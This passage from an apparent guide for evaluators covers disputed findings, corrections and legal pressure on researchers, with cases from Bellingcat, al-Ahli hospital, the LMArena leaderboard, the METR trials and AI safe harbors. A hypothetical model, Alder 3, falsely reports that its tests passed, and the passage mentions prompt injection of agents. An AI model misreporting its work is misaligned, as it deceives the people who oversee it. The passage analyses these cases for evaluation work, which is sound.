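The ruling has no legal force. Admissibility also means only that a jury may see the video, and jurors could still disbelieve it. Bellingcat and GLAN were testing their own method, and the supposedly independent expert was a fictional character played by Nick Waters, a Bellingcat analyst. But the judge and barristers were experienced professionals, and the defense cross-examined both witnesses. Swansea University later staged and filmed a mock trial to test how people acting as jurors respond to such evidence.

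GLAN and Bellingcat used lessons from the hearing to revise their method, which they published in December 2022. Bellingcat says its justice unit uses the method to gather evidence in line with rules on admissibility, so that it is suitable for later legal proceedings. Journalists and campaigners often decide to go to court only after they have published, when it may be too late to record how they found their evidence.

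AI evaluators can copy the agreed list of weaknesses fairly easily. If the evaluator and the developer sign a page of undisputed facts, such as the model version, the number of runs and which logs are missing, readers can concentrate on what the two disagree about. The evaluator also needs someone who did the work and can explain each choice under questioning. Before publication, a colleague who had no part in the test can cross-examine that person on the draft as the developer's lawyer would.

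## Handling a disputed finding and correcting errors

A report that holds up under a colleague's close questioning can still draw objections after publication, and some of those objections will be right. An evaluator can handle objections in four steps.

1. Work out whether the dispute is about the data, the method, the interpretation or the investigator's motives. Critics often mix these together.
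2. Release whatever would settle it, or explain who holds the missing evidence.
3. Answer the strongest critic, who may not be the loudest.
4. Keep the claim, narrow it or withdraw it, and announce the choice.

The table applies the first two steps to the Alder 3 example.

| Dispute | Possible objection | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Some transcripts are missing or altered | The full set, with the hashes from the day of the test |
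| Method | The grader miscounts false reports | The grading rules, and a recount by someone else |
| Interpretation | The model misread an error message and did not lie | New runs with a clearer message |
| Motive | A rival developer paid for the test | The funding terms, and a rerun by an evaluator with no such tie |

A question about motive deserves an answer, but a hostile critic can still be right about the method, as Bellingcat found in 2015.

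### The Russian satellite images of MH17

On July 21, 2014, four days after the crash of Flight MH17, Russia's defense ministry published six satellite pictures that seemed to implicate Ukraine. The ministry claimed that Picture 4 showed a Ukrainian base on July 17 with a Buk missile launcher missing, and that Picture 5 showed two Ukrainian Buks in a field that same morning.

Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) stated that it "clearly and undoubtedly" demonstrated that the images' dates were false and that someone had modified the images in Photoshop. Bellingcat had quite different evidence for each claim.

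To check the dates, the team compared the pictures with dated images on Google Earth, a comparison anyone could repeat. A vehicle at the base was leaking fluid. No pool was visible on May 30, but there was a small one in the ministry's Picture 3, a larger one in Picture 4 and a much larger one on June 19. Patches of vegetation changed in the same order. Bellingcat concluded that Picture 4 was taken between June 1 and June 18, about a month before the date on it. Marks in the soil suggested that Picture 5 was also older than its stated date and was taken before July 15.

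Bellingcat relied mainly on error level analysis for the claim about editing. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and usually loses a little more each time someone saves it. The analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each part changes. A patch pasted in from another file may have a different compression history, so it may change by a different amount.

But the amount of change also depends on what the picture shows. Sharp edges and fine texture usually change more than smooth areas, so a vehicle in a plain field can stand out even if nobody has edited it. Resizing and repeated saving make the result even harder to interpret, and the ministry's pictures were small, labeled presentation slides. Bellingcat compared the suspicious cloud in Picture 4 with a cloud on Google Earth, but one comparison cannot show how often the method produces false alarms.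 Bellingcat also called the editing of the enlarged insets in Picture 5 "unquestionable". That was true but proved little, because whoever made the slide had obviously added the insets.

Jens Kriese, a German image forensics expert, told Der Spiegel that Bellingcat's approach was not very robust. He also pointed out that a trace of Photoshop in a file proves nothing about deception, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2015). Sputnik also reported that Neal Krawetz, creator of the online tool Bellingcat used, said his company had nothing to do with the report. Sputnik had an obvious interest in discrediting Bellingcat, but the objection to the method was sound.

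Der Spiegel at first reported the claim as fact. It published the interview with Kriese on June 3, and its online editor-in-chief, Florian Harms, then wrote that two sentences should have been more cautious, according to Sputnik. One stated that Bellingcat had exposed a picture as fake, and the other was the headline "How Russia manipulated the MH17 evidence". Harms was right to include it because many people read only the headline.

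Later evidence mostly supported Bellingcat's conclusion. In June 2015, Bellingcat (2015) published a commercial satellite image of the same base, taken on July 17 within 36 minutes of the time on the Russian picture. The two images did not match, which supported the argument about the dates without using error level analysis.

In July 2016, Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, examined two of the slides with Tungstène, a professional forensic program. It checks compression in several ways and looks for copied pixels and differences in photographic noise. They concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added the left-hand cloud in Picture 4. They also found that the launchers in Picture 5 resembled the added labels more than the surrounding ground. The researchers judged both slides worthless as evidence and asked Russia for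 the originals.

They were less sure what had happened to the launchers, and wrote that the changes could range from sharpening them to adding them. The ministry had said it blurred the field to hide the satellite's resolution, which might explain part of the difference. Higgins went further, telling Radio Free Europe that the editing included "the addition of clouds and Buk missile launchers". According to the same report, reposted by the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG, Bellingcat had invited Lewis to do the analysis. The 2016 work was therefore a better test of the same low-quality slides, by people Bellingcat had chosen. Krawetz rejected it too, calling it "outright fraud", as Parry (2016) reports in *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report*. That accusation would need evidence that the researchers had meant to deceive.

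The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek found that the launchers in Picture 5 appear at the wrong angle for any view the satellite could have had, according to a reader's comment quoting him under Dill and colleagues' post. His finding depends on orbits and geometry, so a fault in the compression analysis would not affect it.

None of this makes error level analysis a good method. Suppose it flags 90% of altered pictures and also 60% of unaltered ones. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a picture was altered should raise that estimate only to 60% after a flag. The flag is weak evidence even if the picture later turns out to be altered. An investigator who keeps using the method because it was right once will eventually accuse someone falsely.

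The weak argument also drew attention away from the strong one. Bellingcat would have done better to withdraw the error level analysis and keep the dating, which critics could check for themselves. Similarly, if a second team confirms an evaluator's result but finds that the original grader was unreliable, the evaluator can keep the result based on the second team's evidence but should stop citing the original grader's.

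### What hit al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 pm on October 17, 2023, an explosion in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City killed and injured many civilians. Palestinian officials blamed an Israeli airstrike, and Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket. Gaza's health ministry counted 471 deaths, while US intelligence estimated a figure at the low end of 100 to 300, according to VOA.

Several experienced groups studied much the same videos and photographs and did not agree.

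| Group | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AP, October 2023 | Video of a rocket breaking up in the sky shortly before the blast | A rocket fired from inside Gaza probably broke up and fell on the hospital |
| The New York Times, October 2023 | The same footage, matched with other cameras | The object in the video probably came from Israel, exploded miles away and did not cause the blast; the cause remained unknown |
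| Forensic Architecture, a London research group, October 2023 | The shape of the crater and the spread of fragments | The projectile probably came from the northeast, which did not fit Israel's account |
| Human Rights Watch, November 2023 | The sound, the fireball, the size of the crater, and the splatter and fragments around it | An apparent rocket-propelled munition of a kind Palestinian groups commonly use; who fired it was unknown |

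These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. AP and the Times did disagree about the object in the video. But a rocket could have hit the hospital even if that video showed something else, so the Times removed one piece of evidence for the Israeli account without disproving it. Forensic Architecture mainly examined direction, and Human Rights Watch mainly examined the type of weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the explosion at Al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza apparently involved a rocket, and that further investigation was needed to determine who had launched it. The headline in the newsletter Daily Alert, *Explosion at Al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza Caused by Palestinian Rocket* (2023), stated both points as fact. An organization whose findings are overstated in this way should ask for a correction, even if the stronger version makes its work look better.

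More analysis of the same footage is unlikely to end the dispute. According to Middle East Eye's *Human Rights Watch calls for impartial investigation into al-Ahli hospital blast*, Palestinian officials hold pieces of the munition and had promised to release them but had not. Those pieces could identify the weapon, and radar records and original recordings, some probably held by Israel, could help show where it came from. Until outsiders can examine this evidence, the careful position is that a rocket-propelled munition seems more likely than a large air-dropped bomb, and that nobody has publicly proved who fired it.

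AI evaluators can reach a similar impasse when two teams read the same transcripts and disagree about why a model did something. If the developer can still run the model, new tests will help more than another reading of the transcripts.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena's reply

On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>). Developers advertise high scores, so the rules for entering a model matter.

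*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the rules favored a few large companies. A developer could test several versions of a model privately, withdraw those that did badly, and release the one with the best score. The paper's researchers collected votes from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them, a method they admitted was approximate. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found no private versions from academic labs.

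Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty interval of roughly 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so a developer who enters two identical copies and reports the better score gains about 6 points on average. With 27 copies, the gain would be about 22 points.

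The researchers had a stake in the subject because several worked at Cohere, which makes Aya and competes on the leaderboard. The paper disclosed that Cohere's four private entries in the period were the researchers' own experiments. They did not tell LMArena that two copies were identical, which made the test more realistic but used volunteers' votes without the operator's informed agreement. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena countered that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, counting vision models, which was more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. That is relevant to the charge of favoritism but doesn't affect the statistics.

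LMArena's other objections were mostly about data and method.

| Claim in the paper | LMArena's objection | How the dispute stands |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies can get different scores | The intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise | Both are right, because a developer who picks the higher score benefits from that noise |
| Private testing can add about 100 points | The figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks as new votes arrive | The objection to the size is persuasive; the paper also gives 50 points for 20 versions elsewhere, which doesn't fit 100 points for 10 |
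| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used ArenaHard, 500 fixed questions with an AI judge | The researchers narrowed the claim |
| Open-source models make up 8.8% | Open models make up 40.9% | Much of the gap comes from whether to count models with downloadable weights but otherwise closed development |

The 112% was a relative gain, from a 23.5% win rate against a Llama model to 49.9%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The original abstract attributed the gain to "the arena distribution", but the NeurIPS conference abstract specifies ArenaHard. The paper now includes the intervals that LMArena complained were missing. Its conflicting simulation figures may be left over from an incomplete revision. Authors who correct a number should search for every other place they used it.

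Willison thought LMArena's first response skipped the most interesting point, that companies could pick the best of dozens of private scores. LMArena's later argument about new votes addresses only part of this, because new votes remove the luck from a score but not a real advantage with Arena's voters. If a developer releases whichever of 27 versions those voters like best, later voters will probably like it too, although it may not be the best at anything else. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. More data cannot settle that disagreement, but publishing the number of private versions would let readers decide how much this selection matters to them.

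LMArena had already seen how far a tested model could differ from the released one. In April 2025 it stated that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to please human voters (Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version. This was a good response because readers could see for themselves what the voters had preferred.

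Some of the rules changed after the paper. LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish a list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1. Under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release, but promises only to share portions of the data periodically. Developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them, with no fixed limit and no duty to publish the scores, so the researchers did not get the ban on choosing scores that they had called their most urgent demand.

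### METR's trial of AI tools and developer speed

METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed down 16 experienced programmers. The result surprised so many people, including the programmers, that it was certain to draw objections. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), who reported the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had prepared for objections when they designed it.

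The programmers worked on large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each listed real tasks and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. This order stopped anyone from choosing easier tasks for one group. The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and were paid $150 an hour. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

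The 19% slowdown is an estimate of the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time without it, minus 1. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time and afterward still believed they had saved 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

The raw averages differed by 34%. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own predictions, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%. METR chose the smaller figure. Other reasonable calculations also showed a slowdown.

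Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects, and evidence against six. The other ten remained unclear. The trial was too small to prove any single explanation, but there were fairly direct tests of three objections.

- **The programmers didn't know the tool.** Only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours.
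- **They broke the rules.** Researchers found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings, too few to explain the result.
- **They reported their own times.** This is a real weakness, though alternative measures gave a similar slowdown. The researchers also went through 143 hours of recordings by hand to see how people had spent their time.

Another objection was that programmers who depend on AI might refuse to join a study that sometimes forbids it. METR classed this as unclear in 2025, and it became the main problem in the second trial.

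That trial covered more than 800 tasks. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Another admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Withholding tasks can distort the result. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 50 tasks and by 50% on another 50 of equal length, an average saving of 30%. If programmers withhold 30 of the second group from the trial, the measured saving will be only about 21%.

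The intervals around the second trial's estimates were wide, from a 38% saving to a 9% loss for the returning programmers and from a 15% saving to a 9% loss for the new ones. METR called the data unreliable and did not present either estimate as a replacement for the 2025 result. People posted the returning programmers' 18% saving without that warning and, as Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR’s developer productivity research*, presented it as a new finding.

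METR also released the data from both trials, so critics could analyze it themselves instead of speculating. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used the later data to estimate speedups of about 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Its author deliberately chose some assumptions that favored high speedups, so these estimates are exploratory and don't settle the question.

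A correction is for something that was wrong when it was published. A later trial with newer tools does not make the 2025 paper wrong, so METR had no reason to correct it. An evaluator in this position should instead add a dated link to the new work at the top of the old report.

### What published correction policies require

| | Bellingcat | OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists | Arena |
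|---|---|---|---|
| How errors come in | Researchers report them to editors and senior staff | Readers use a form to describe the error, explain why it needs correcting and leave contact details | Users send feedback by email or on GitHub |
| Who decides | Not specified | The editor in chief | Not specified |
| What readers see | A note at the bottom of the article | A note at the bottom; a clarification if the wording was accurate but unclear; sometimes an editor's note for context | A log of changes to the scoring method |

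Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* doesn't require a correction note for spelling mistakes unless they affect something like a person's name. OCCRP's *Corrections Policy* is clearer about how an outsider can complain and what happens next. But OCCRP's editor in chief has the final say on its own stories, so an evaluator with a serious dispute might want someone outside the organization to decide. Both policies put the note at the bottom, but it belongs at the top if the error changes the main finding, because a reader who stops after the first paragraph would otherwise miss it.

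Neither policy covers a fault in a scoring method, which can change hundreds of results at once. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the correction of one such fault. Arena had measured how reliably models used a command line by counting the turns they took to recover from an error, so a model that made no errors got no credit. Arena explained the fault, switched to counting failures per command, and told readers that many models had moved on the leaderboard. An evaluator should also keep the old scores available, so that people who cited them can see what changed.

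### A correction for a faulty grader

Suppose the evaluator published the Alder 3 result, 20 false reports in 500 runs, along with a statement that an older model, Alder 2, did worse. A second evaluator then finds a fault in the automated grader. The correction could read like this:

> **Correction, December 1, 2026.** On November 16 we reported that Alder 3 falsely claimed to have passed tests in 20 of 500 runs (4%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 10%). We have now confirmed 31 such runs (6%, interval 3% to 13%). Our grader checked only the model's last message, so it missed 14 runs in which the model made the false claim earlier and never took it back. It also wrongly flagged 3 runs in which the model was quoting its instructions. A second evaluator found the fault on November 20, and we put a warning on the report that day. We repaired the grader and ran it on all 500 transcripts. Two people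 then read every run that either version had flagged, plus 60 others chosen at random. They found no false claims among the 60, but about 20 could remain in the unread runs, and the new interval does not allow for these. We still conclude that Alder 3 sometimes reports success when its tests have not run. We withdraw our claim that it does so less often than Alder 2, because the faulty grader also scored Alder 2 and we have not rechecked those runs. The original report, both sets of grades and both grader versions are available with this notice. We have informed the developer and the news outlets that we know repeated the 4% figure.

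The new figure comes first because many readers will stop there. The next two paragraphs let others check the repair, and in the fourth the evaluator keeps one claim and withdraws another. The evaluator should not quietly recalculate the Alder 2 comparison by applying the repaired grader to only one model, because the two models would then have been tested differently.

This error had made Alder 3 look better than it was. An evaluator who checks the grader only after a developer objects will mostly miss such errors, and over time the corrections will push the published results in the developers' favor, even if each is accurate. Rereading a random sample of old transcripts every few months would catch errors in both directions.

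## Keeping the work going under pressure from companies and governments

An evaluator who corrects errors promptly can answer criticism of the evidence well, but a company or government that dislikes a finding may target the investigator instead. It may cut off access, sue, demand private documents, ban the investigator's organization, restrict its staff's travel, spy on them or attack their reputations. Most documented cases come from research on social media and on Russia's wars, where outsiders have been criticizing powerful subjects for longer than in AI.

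### Banned accounts and closed data tools

In 2020, researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that collected the political ads Facebook showed to volunteers, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The team published the results in a database called the Ad Observatory. That October, Facebook told the team to stop because its terms of service prohibited automated collection. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, which cut them off from its own ad data and from CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts.

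Facebook said it was protecting the privacy of people who had not agreed to the extension gathering their information, and that a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. The worry was reasonable in general, since an academic's app had once harvested data on millions of Facebook users for the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but it applied poorly to this case. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined the extension's code and found that it did not collect volunteers' posts or information about their friends. The people who had not agreed were mostly advertisers, whose ads were already public. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

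The extension ran in volunteers' browsers, so it did not need the researchers' accounts. A company can quickly end research that depends on one login, but stopping volunteers from donating data is much harder. An outside privacy review before a tool launches also helps, because readers can then compare the company's accusation with the review.

AI developers have also suspended researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge how common or how justified the suspensions were. It does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator produced close copies of film stills.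 Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions quickly cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

A company can also remove access without accusing anyone. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists had embarrassed the company by using it to publish daily lists of the most popular posts. Meta said its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was more complete, and in some ways it was, because it showed how often people had viewed a post. But applicants had to work for an academic or nonprofit institution, which excluded most newsrooms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for researchers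 to get public data.

Researchers who rely on a company's tool should export what data they lawfully can while it still works, much as the Syrian Archive copied videos before YouTube removed them. They can also collect data from a second source alongside the tool for a few months, so they know how the two compare before one disappears.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

In July 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused CCDH of scraping posts in breach of its terms of service and of using someone else's login to get data from an analytics firm. Platforms have a legitimate interest in limiting scraping, because scrapers can collect personal data on a huge scale. But X sought tens of millions of dollars for the loss of advertisers who left after the reports came out,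 a loss the scraping itself had not caused. X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets a judge throw out a weak lawsuit over speech on a public issue early and makes the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. CCDH still needed eight months and good lawyers to win the dismissal, which X appealed. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit.

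A careful record of where each piece of data came from, and under whose license, would give a company fewer grounds to sue. Insurance helps with the remaining risk. Suppose a small nonprofit has a 2% chance each year of a case that costs $500,000 to defend. The average cost is $10,000 a year, which the nonprofit can probably afford, but it would have to close if it had to pay the full $500,000 at once.

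The nonprofit has to buy the insurance before trouble starts, as some critics of OpenAI discovered in 2025. While fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. According to Particle News, it sought information about donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the seven had no part in the lawsuit, and the other had only filed a supporting brief. Groups reported that insurers had turned them down and that legal work had slowed them.

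The targets included very small organizations. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how a man with legal documents came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy campaign group, during dinner. In an account quoted in *OpenAI #15* (thezvi), Calvin says OpenAI also wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode had worked on. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and denied that Musk was involved with Encode.

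OpenAI said the subpoenas were relevant to the litigation. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said it wanted to know whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had funded them. That could justify asking a group about contact with Musk or money from him. It is much harder to see how private discussions of a state bill would help decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the subpoenas.

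The lawsuit ended without settling whether the requests were proper, and by then the nonprofits had already borne the costs. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

An evaluator who receives a subpoena should have a lawyer object to requests that go beyond the case, and must not delete anything. Evaluators are safer if they decide how long to keep emails before any subpoena arrives, and tell confidential sources that a court might one day order the evaluator to identify them. Evaluators who work inside a company also hold its secrets, which another party's lawyers may demand. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests including a procedure for such demands in the access agreement, so that the evaluator and the developer can coordinate their response.

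### Legal and technical safe harbor

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, account bans or both. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for instructions that its developer forbids it to give, to see whether it refuses. A legal safe harbor would stop the developer from suing over this, but automated filters might still ban the evaluator's account before the test is finished. The evaluator therefore also needs a technical safe harbor, which protects against account bans.

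In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise both, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The legal part was written for the United States, where two laws worried researchers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. Researchers had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had recently argued in a copyright case that The New York Times had in effect hacked its models by testing them.

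| | Legal safe harbor | Technical safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | The developer will not sue over good-faith research and treats it as authorized | The developer will make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts |
| Further promises | It waives conflicting terms of service for this purpose, and says publicly that the research was in good faith if someone else sues | It offers independent review of applications for access, a transparent appeal against bans, and reinstatement after a mistake |
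| What researchers must do | Test only permitted systems, protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and usually keep them confidential for up to 90 days | The same |
| What it cannot do | Prevent a criminal prosecution | Give access to a model that the developer has not released |

The proposal covers any behavior that the terms of service prohibit, such as hate speech or dangerous advice. Existing promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into other people's accounts. Criminal law is up to governments, and CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But that policy was not written with tests of a chatbot's advice in mind.

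One objection is that bad actors would claim protection too. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could say it was for research, and the developer could not quickly tell whether that was true. Longpre and colleagues reply that nobody would get immunity in advance. Researchers would have to show afterward that they had followed the rules, so a criminal would be no safer than before. Brundage and colleagues agree and would withdraw protection from anyone who misused sensitive information or broke other laws.

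This reply works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine what someone did before deciding whether to protect them. It is weaker for account bans, because if a developer leaves an account open until it has judged the user's motives, it may be too late to take back what the model revealed. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers beforehand and take responsibility for misuse traced to their access keys. A developer unwilling to share this decision could run a transparent appeals process instead. Approval in advance would probably stop most false claims, but it would also favor people backed by a university, and someone like Higgins in 2012 would have had trouble getting approved.

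The number of bans makes a good appeals process worth having. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. These figures don't show how many of the banned users were researchers, or how many people never bothered to appeal. If 1% of the banned users had claimed to be researchers, Anthropic would have had 114,000 claims to assess. That would be a lot of work, but it already handles more than three times as many appeals.

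Someone also has to decide what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. This made their promises much less useful, because a company could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. Longpre and colleagues considered ending this "sole discretion" the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

### Which developers offer protection now

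In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In June 2025, the official *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, supported safe harbors for third-party evaluators. Protection has improved since then, but piecemeal.

OpenAI had already widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, these include cases where someone takes control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The payments show that OpenAI welcomes such reports, but they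 do not guarantee that it won't suspend the researcher's account. OpenAI also requires people who send it encrypted reports of security incidents to share the information "unconditionally", which is hard to reconcile with agreeing on a publication date.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a ready-made safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. It covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any company that had adopted the new terms. For its older security safe harbor, HackerOne rules out research done for extortion. It also advises companies and researchers who disagree about good faith to look to common security practice.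 That advice would help less in AI, where researchers have few settled practices.

The strongest promise is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's text, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators over their tests or publications. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

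1. They do not deliberately disrupt the model's service without permission.
2. They do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law, and they delete any they come across as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety.
4. They do not use findings to threaten anyone. Publishing under a policy and timeline agreed beforehand does not count as a threat.
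5. They follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Signatories also have to give enough of these evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

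The Code covers both kinds of safe harbor, and its deadline of about six weeks is shorter than the 90 days in the 2024 proposal. But each company publishes its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so an amateur the company has not accepted may have no protection. The Code is also voluntary. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying law in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An evaluator outside the EU's scheme can still ask for the same five conditions in a contract, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer could publish such a promise without waiting for a law.

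### Official bans, surveillance and exile

Governments, unlike companies, can make it a crime to support an investigative organization. In July 2022 Russia declared Bellingcat an "undesirable" organization, claiming that it threatened the country's security. Anyone in Russia who takes part in an undesirable organization's work or gives it money risks prosecution. Bellingcat was based in the Netherlands and kept publishing, so the ban mainly endangered its sources, donors and contributors inside Russia. An organization in this position can protect these people by leaving their names out of its files and refusing small donations from the country.

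Christo Grozev led much of Bellingcat's work on the suspects in the Skripal and Navalny poisonings. Russia put him on a wanted list in December 2022, and a Moscow court ordered his arrest in April 2023. Meanwhile, a group of Bulgarians working for Russia followed him through Austria, Montenegro and Spain, broke into his apartment in Vienna and stole a computer. They discussed kidnapping or killing him. Jan Marsalek, an Austrian fugitive living in Russia, directed them. In 2025 a British court sentenced six members of the group and gave the leader more than ten years in prison.

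Surveillance can isolate investigators even if nobody attacks them. The British film academy withdrew Grozev's invitation to its 2023 awards because it considered his presence a security risk, although a film about Navalny that featured him won a prize that night. Investigators can make spying harder by keeping travel plans private, encrypting their computers and storing sensitive files away from home. These precautions wouldn't reliably stop a state that is willing to send people after them, so they also need police contacts in the country where they live.

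The Conflict Intelligence Team, which tracks the Russian military, had to move its whole organization out of Russia. Ruslan Leviev founded it in 2014 and ran it from Moscow, where he received death threats and a stranger attacked him. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the team announced that it had left the country, and it continued its work from Georgia. Russian authorities charged Leviev under a new law against "fake" news about the army, and in 2023 a court sentenced him in his absence to 11 years in prison. The team had long kept most members' names secret. It worked largely from material it could reach from anywhere, so its members still had access to their evidence after leaving their homes.

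Democracies have put pressure on researchers too. On December 23, 2025, the US State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The others were four leaders of three groups that work on online harm, including Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH. The department accused all five of trying to force American platforms to censor Americans. The accusation had some basis in Breton's case, because as a commissioner he had legal power over the platforms and publicly threatened to use it. The groups could criticize the platforms and lobby advertisers and governments, but they could not force a company to remove anything. Ahmed, a permanent resident of the United States, sued, and two days after the announcement a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

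An organization can limit the damage from travel bans by making sure its work never depends on one person crossing a border. Staff with different passports can present findings in different countries, and a recorded briefing or a local partner can replace a visit. This is harder for embedded evaluators, who may have to be at a developer's offices in California to read its records.

### The 2026 political attacks on AI evaluators

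In September 2026, while American AI companies and officials were arguing over who should test AI systems, critics attacked the evaluator METR for its ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also saw existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies.

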